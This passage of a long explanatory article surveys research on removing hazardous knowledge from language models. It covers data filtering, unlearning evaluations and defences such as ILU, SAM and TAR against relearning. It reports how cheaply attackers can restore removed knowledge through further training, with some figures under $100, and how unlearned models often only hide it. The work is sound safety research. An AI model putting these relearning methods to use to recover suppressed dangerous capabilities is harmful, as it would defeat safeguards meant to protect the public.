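The last condition, that the knowledge stays removed, depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning chiefly for companies that keep their weights private and can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. IBM hopes to correct open models before release, which is harder to achieve because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and a few hundred training steps are often enough to undo unlearning.

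### Filtering the data before training

Developers can remove hazardous text from the training data before they train a model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological-threat text, more than ten times as many as models protected by methods applied after training.

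Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

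Filtering is more durable than unlearning, but it can still be reversed at low cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable training data and the knowledge to use it could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100 of computing. Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences, at a cost of $47 to $79. That model has three billion weights.

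Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared filtering with unlearning, again using medicine as the stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They measured how much medical text a filtered model of about one billion weights had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. The model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and only 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. A third approach took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps of the original training. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens in the original training.

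Another approach keeps the hazardous text in the training data but trains the model to store the resulting knowledge in designated weights, which the developer can then remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this preserved more useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting, in tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia. The approach requires more computation than filtering. One training run can yield models with and without the hazardous knowledge, so the approach would also suit Li and colleagues' plan to give approved researchers the full version.

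All these methods have to be in place before or during training. Unlearning remains the cheaper option for a finished model, though its supporters do not expect it to be enough alone. Kadhe and colleagues adopt the IBM co-written survey's view that unlearning complements alignment training and can come before or after it. Li and colleagues call it "one piece" of a larger solution that might include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works regardless of a model's knowledge. Cooper and colleagues, despite their objections, also accept it as one measure among others. If other safeguards are in place, unlearning can be useful without fully meeting all four conditions, provided it makes misuse harder for people who cannot alter the weights.

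O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence that combining defences helps. They took their filtered models and added circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The combination withstood several attacks better than either defence alone and stopped the models from using hazardous passages supplied with the question. When the attackers both trained the model further and supplied the passage, every defence failed.

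## Testing whether the knowledge is gone and stays gone

A low WMDP score cannot by itself show that hazardous knowledge is gone. Liu and colleagues' survey proposes a wider set of tests of how thoroughly the procedure removes the knowledge, what else the model can still do and how efficient the procedure is.

### The survey's tests

The most direct test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. TOFU makes this practical by using invented authors, but the comparison is rarely possible for knowledge from pretraining. Retraining is expensive, finding every relevant document is difficult, and each deletion request would need its own retraining. As a substitute, Liu and colleagues mention testing the model on texts from a similar field that it never saw in training. Its performance on them roughly indicates how a retrained model would do on the forget set.

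A developer can also ask harder questions that are still within the unlearning scope. For Hina Ameen, the developer might reword the question about her name or ask which sea is nearest to her birthplace, which a model can answer only if it still connects her with Karachi. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning from English examples may not carry over to other languages.

Multi-step questions help test unlearning because a model can infer a missing fact from what it still knows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that related knowledge can greatly weaken unlearning even when the fact itself seems to be gone. Even related knowledge in which the model had little confidence had this effect.

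Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, for example by looking at how well the model predicts it. After successful unlearning, a forgotten text should look like one the model never saw. The test matters most for privacy, but Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even the best versions struggle to tell a language model's training texts from other texts. A test that finds no trace of a text after unlearning might therefore have found none before unlearning either.

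The developer must then check what the model has kept. Since the damage tends to be greatest close to the forgotten material, Liu and colleagues recommend hard questions just outside the scope of what was unlearned. For example, a model that has unlearned economics should be tested on econometrics. They also recommend testing "emergent" abilities, which tend to appear only in larger models and which standard language tasks may miss.

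Greater forgetting often reduces retained ability, so Liu and colleagues advocate judging methods by a Pareto front. A method is on the front if no other method does at least as well on both forgetting and retained ability and better on one of them. In the Zephyr-7B experiments, NPO with WAGLE forgot slightly more than plain NPO and scored 12 points higher on MMLU, so plain NPO is off the front. SPUNGE forgot more than RMU but scored slightly lower on MMLU, so neither excludes the other from the front, and the choice between them depends on what the developer values.

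Unlearning takes memory as well as computing time. Some methods that train only a small number of added weights still have to hold the whole model in memory. Liu and colleagues also want to know how well a method works as the forget set grows, and whether a small core of examples would work as well as the full set. Repeated deletion requests add to the difficulty, because each new round of unlearning or fine-tuning can damage the model's abilities or undo earlier unlearning.

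### Certificates and an Algorithm Card

Tests can reveal that unlearning has failed, but they cannot prove that it has succeeded. Liu and colleagues therefore call for work on certified unlearning, which would come with a mathematical guarantee. In a common form of the guarantee, every set *S* of possible models satisfies

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{unlearned model}\in S)}{P(\text{retrained model}\in S)}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}$$

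If ε is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, which is called exact unlearning. Existing methods with such guarantees are generally limited to smaller models and require training from scratch. Such a guarantee also would not solve the safety problem, because the retrained model is a poor guide to safety.

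They also propose an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card", which would record who was involved, which data the developer meant to remove, how the method was implemented and how the model did in evaluations. An outsider could then see what a developer claims to have done, but not whether the claim is true. Liu and colleagues describe data forging, in which a dishonest developer substitutes other training examples that would have led to nearly the same weights, then falsely claims to have erased a record. Researchers are still working out how easily an auditor could detect this.

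### What the usual metrics miss

Ren and colleagues also find current metrics and benchmarks wanting, and call for evaluations that match what a method is meant to do, whether removal or suppression. Their own formal definition of unlearning does not distinguish the two:

$$p_u=\arg\min_{p}\;D(p,\,p^{*})$$

Here *p*\* is the output distribution of the retrained model, *p_u* is the output distribution that unlearning should produce, and *D* measures the distance between two distributions. Like the survey's objective, this definition concerns only outputs, so perfectly suppressing the knowledge satisfies it just as removing the knowledge does.

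In July 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reported that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting. Benchmarks such as TOFU and WMDP use fixed questions, but an attacker who knows how the unlearning was done can adapt.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that does concern the weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

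$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one reveals about the other. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test. They trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that cannot be inferred from the first group. Any improvement on the second group must come from information still in the weights. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts included the dates of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers.

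For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same extra training. This held for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on the material to be kept by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge therefore survived, though the figure slightly overstates how much, because models can guess some answers correctly. If the original model scored 75% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, which is 82% of the original model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

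Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on invented birthdays and then unlearned them. The results suggest that testing on facts added by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining. TOFU uses only facts added this way. Deeb and Roger's own test needs separate, unguessable facts, so they removed the WMDP questions that test skills, which are much of what a safety team wants a model to lose.

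### The Microsoft study

Good TOFU scores can mislead even without further training. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods. A Microsoft Research blog post presenting the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), describes a gap between appearing to forget information and making it resistant to recovery.

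The standard score, forget quality, is the result of TOFU's statistical test and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Gupta and colleagues then tested four of the models, each trained to unlearn two authors, with adversarial prompts. A second language model graded how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

| Method | Forget quality | Responses graded as leaking |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5% |
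| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible substitute answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure, a model with nearly perfect forget quality had a leakage rate only about 13 points lower than a model that had unlearned nothing.

The leakage rates are uncertain. When a person checked ten of the grades, three were wrong. Two counted a false answer as a leak, and one missed a real leak. Gupta and colleagues also give no rate for a model never trained on the two authors, so it is unclear how much of the leakage is guesswork. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is easy to guess from his name.

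Ordinary questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. However, that figure comes from a different measure, based on word overlap, and Gupta and colleagues did not report how the model performed in those languages without unlearning. It is therefore weak evidence that the facts were inaccessible.

The other two methods changed only the input, and they did badly even on the standard score. As the number of forgotten authors rose from two to twenty, forget quality fell from 0.266 to 0.001 for one and from 0.405 to 0.006 for the other. These results support the survey's doubts about input-based methods.

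### IBM's reply to relearning

Unlearning can also be reversed by accident. Many companies fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this can restore hazardous knowledge even when the new task is unrelated to it. Their paper, *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, has nine authors, including the four IBM researchers who worked on R²MU.

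They measured Zephyr-7B's error rate on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 75%. RMU raised it from 36% to 68%. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model separately on six ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, sorting news articles and judging whether film reviews were positive. This lowered the error rate to 42% on average, close to where it had started. NPO raised the error rate only to 52%, but more of its effect lasted, with the rate falling to 47% after fine-tuning.

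Their remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training one model to work well under different conditions. ILU treats later fine-tuning as one of those conditions and adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\; L_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;\,D)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^{2}$$

*L_u* is the loss of an existing method such as RMU or NPO, including its retain term, and ℓ is the ordinary training loss on a fine-tuning dataset *D*. The number *w* multiplies the model's output and stays at 1, so it doesn't affect the answers and only serves to supply a gradient. If changing *w* slightly would lower the loss on *D*, the gradient is not zero and adds a penalty to the training objective. Training therefore favors weights that unlearn the forget set and for which a slight change in *w* would not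 lower the loss on *D*.

The penalty therefore takes little compute, since it needs the slope for one number instead of a simulation of the whole fine-tuning process. But it also guarantees little. A model can have a zero slope for *w* and still change a great deal when fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights, so the evidence for ILU has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, a single dataset of school mathematics problems was enough. RMU with ILU kept an average error rate of 65% across the six tasks, five of which were not used during unlearning, compared with 64% when three datasets were used. For NPO, the averages were 56% with one dataset and 52% with three. Wang and colleagues suggest that each extra dataset makes the optimisation harder, because the unlearning must then be compatible with several kinds of fine-tuning at once. Using the forget set as *D* also worked less well,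 because the unlearning loss pushes the model to do worse on that text, while the penalty may push it to do better.

They use task vectors, the lists of weight changes described earlier, to explain the transfer to new tasks. After NPO, fine-tuning moved the weights partly back along the path that unlearning had taken (the cosine between the two directions was −0.41). After NPO with ILU, it moved them almost at right angles to that path (0.09), so fine-tuning on a new task changed the model without reversing much of the unlearning.

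Wang and colleagues describe the result as a 23% average improvement in robustness over RMU. In the tables, this is a rise in error rate from RMU's 42% to 65%, which is 23 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 55%. Each rate is an average of measurements taken a quarter of the way through fine-tuning, halfway through and at the end. The protection barely affected accuracy on the new tasks, which averaged 82.3%, against 82.4% for plain RMU.

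ILU was less successful at removing the content of BBC news articles from a Llama-2 model. Plain NPO reduced the model's score for word-for-word recall from 58.40 to 2.53, but fine-tuning on a commonsense task brought it back to 57.27. With ILU, the recall score stayed at zero. However, the ILU model still retained much of the articles' content, scoring 48.68 on questions about them after the same fine-tuning, compared with 64.96 for NPO.

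### Flat minima

Deliberate relearning, in which someone trains the model on the forgotten material itself, is a harder test. Sijia Liu's group had already developed a defence against it based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary unlearning looks for weights with a low forget loss. SAM also requires the loss to stay low at nearby weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;L_f(\theta+\delta)$$

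The inner step finds the small change δ, no larger than ρ, that does most to undo the forgetting, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. The result is a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference. Wang and colleagues compared the two defences under a brief relearning attack, again using the error rate on WMDP biology questions:

| Protection | NPO, before and after attack | RMU, before and after attack |
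|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 37% | 68%, 36% |
| ILU | 56%, 50% | 68%, 54% |
| SAM | 56%, 54% | 66%, 60% |

Unprotected RMU lost its entire effect, since the original model's error rate was also 36%. SAM resisted the attack best, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its design for this kind of attack. ILU preserved more than half of the effect, even though its penalty used only mathematics problems. The attack was a single pass over 60 examples, so the table does not show how well either defence would withstand a longer attack. SAM protects only against small changes to the weights, and longer training can move them outside the flat region.

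ILU compares well with another defence, TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards), which simulates attacks during training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR and NPO with ILU both kept an average error rate of 70% through ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 61% for NPO alone. Training took 7,442 minutes (about five days) for TAR, 118 minutes for NPO with ILU, and 15 minutes for NPO alone.

### Inside the unlearned models

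A model can resist retraining and still contain the knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) examines publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. It concludes that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge. The detailed figures here come from 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

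Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, including those unlearned with the methods that looked most successful on the standard test, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the internal computation. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the correct answer seems to form partway through the network and is then suppressed near the output. This is further evidence against classifying gradient ascent and NPO as removal methods. It also suggests that TAR resists fine-tuning because it suppresses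 the knowledge more strongly.

The models that failed to rank the correct answers first had not necessarily lost the knowledge either. For two methods, models ranked the correct answer first 32% to 47% of the time, but this rose to between 72% and 84% when the researchers intervened on the models' activations. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than explaining how to carry out an attack, so these figures do not measure how useful the hidden knowledge would be to an attacker.
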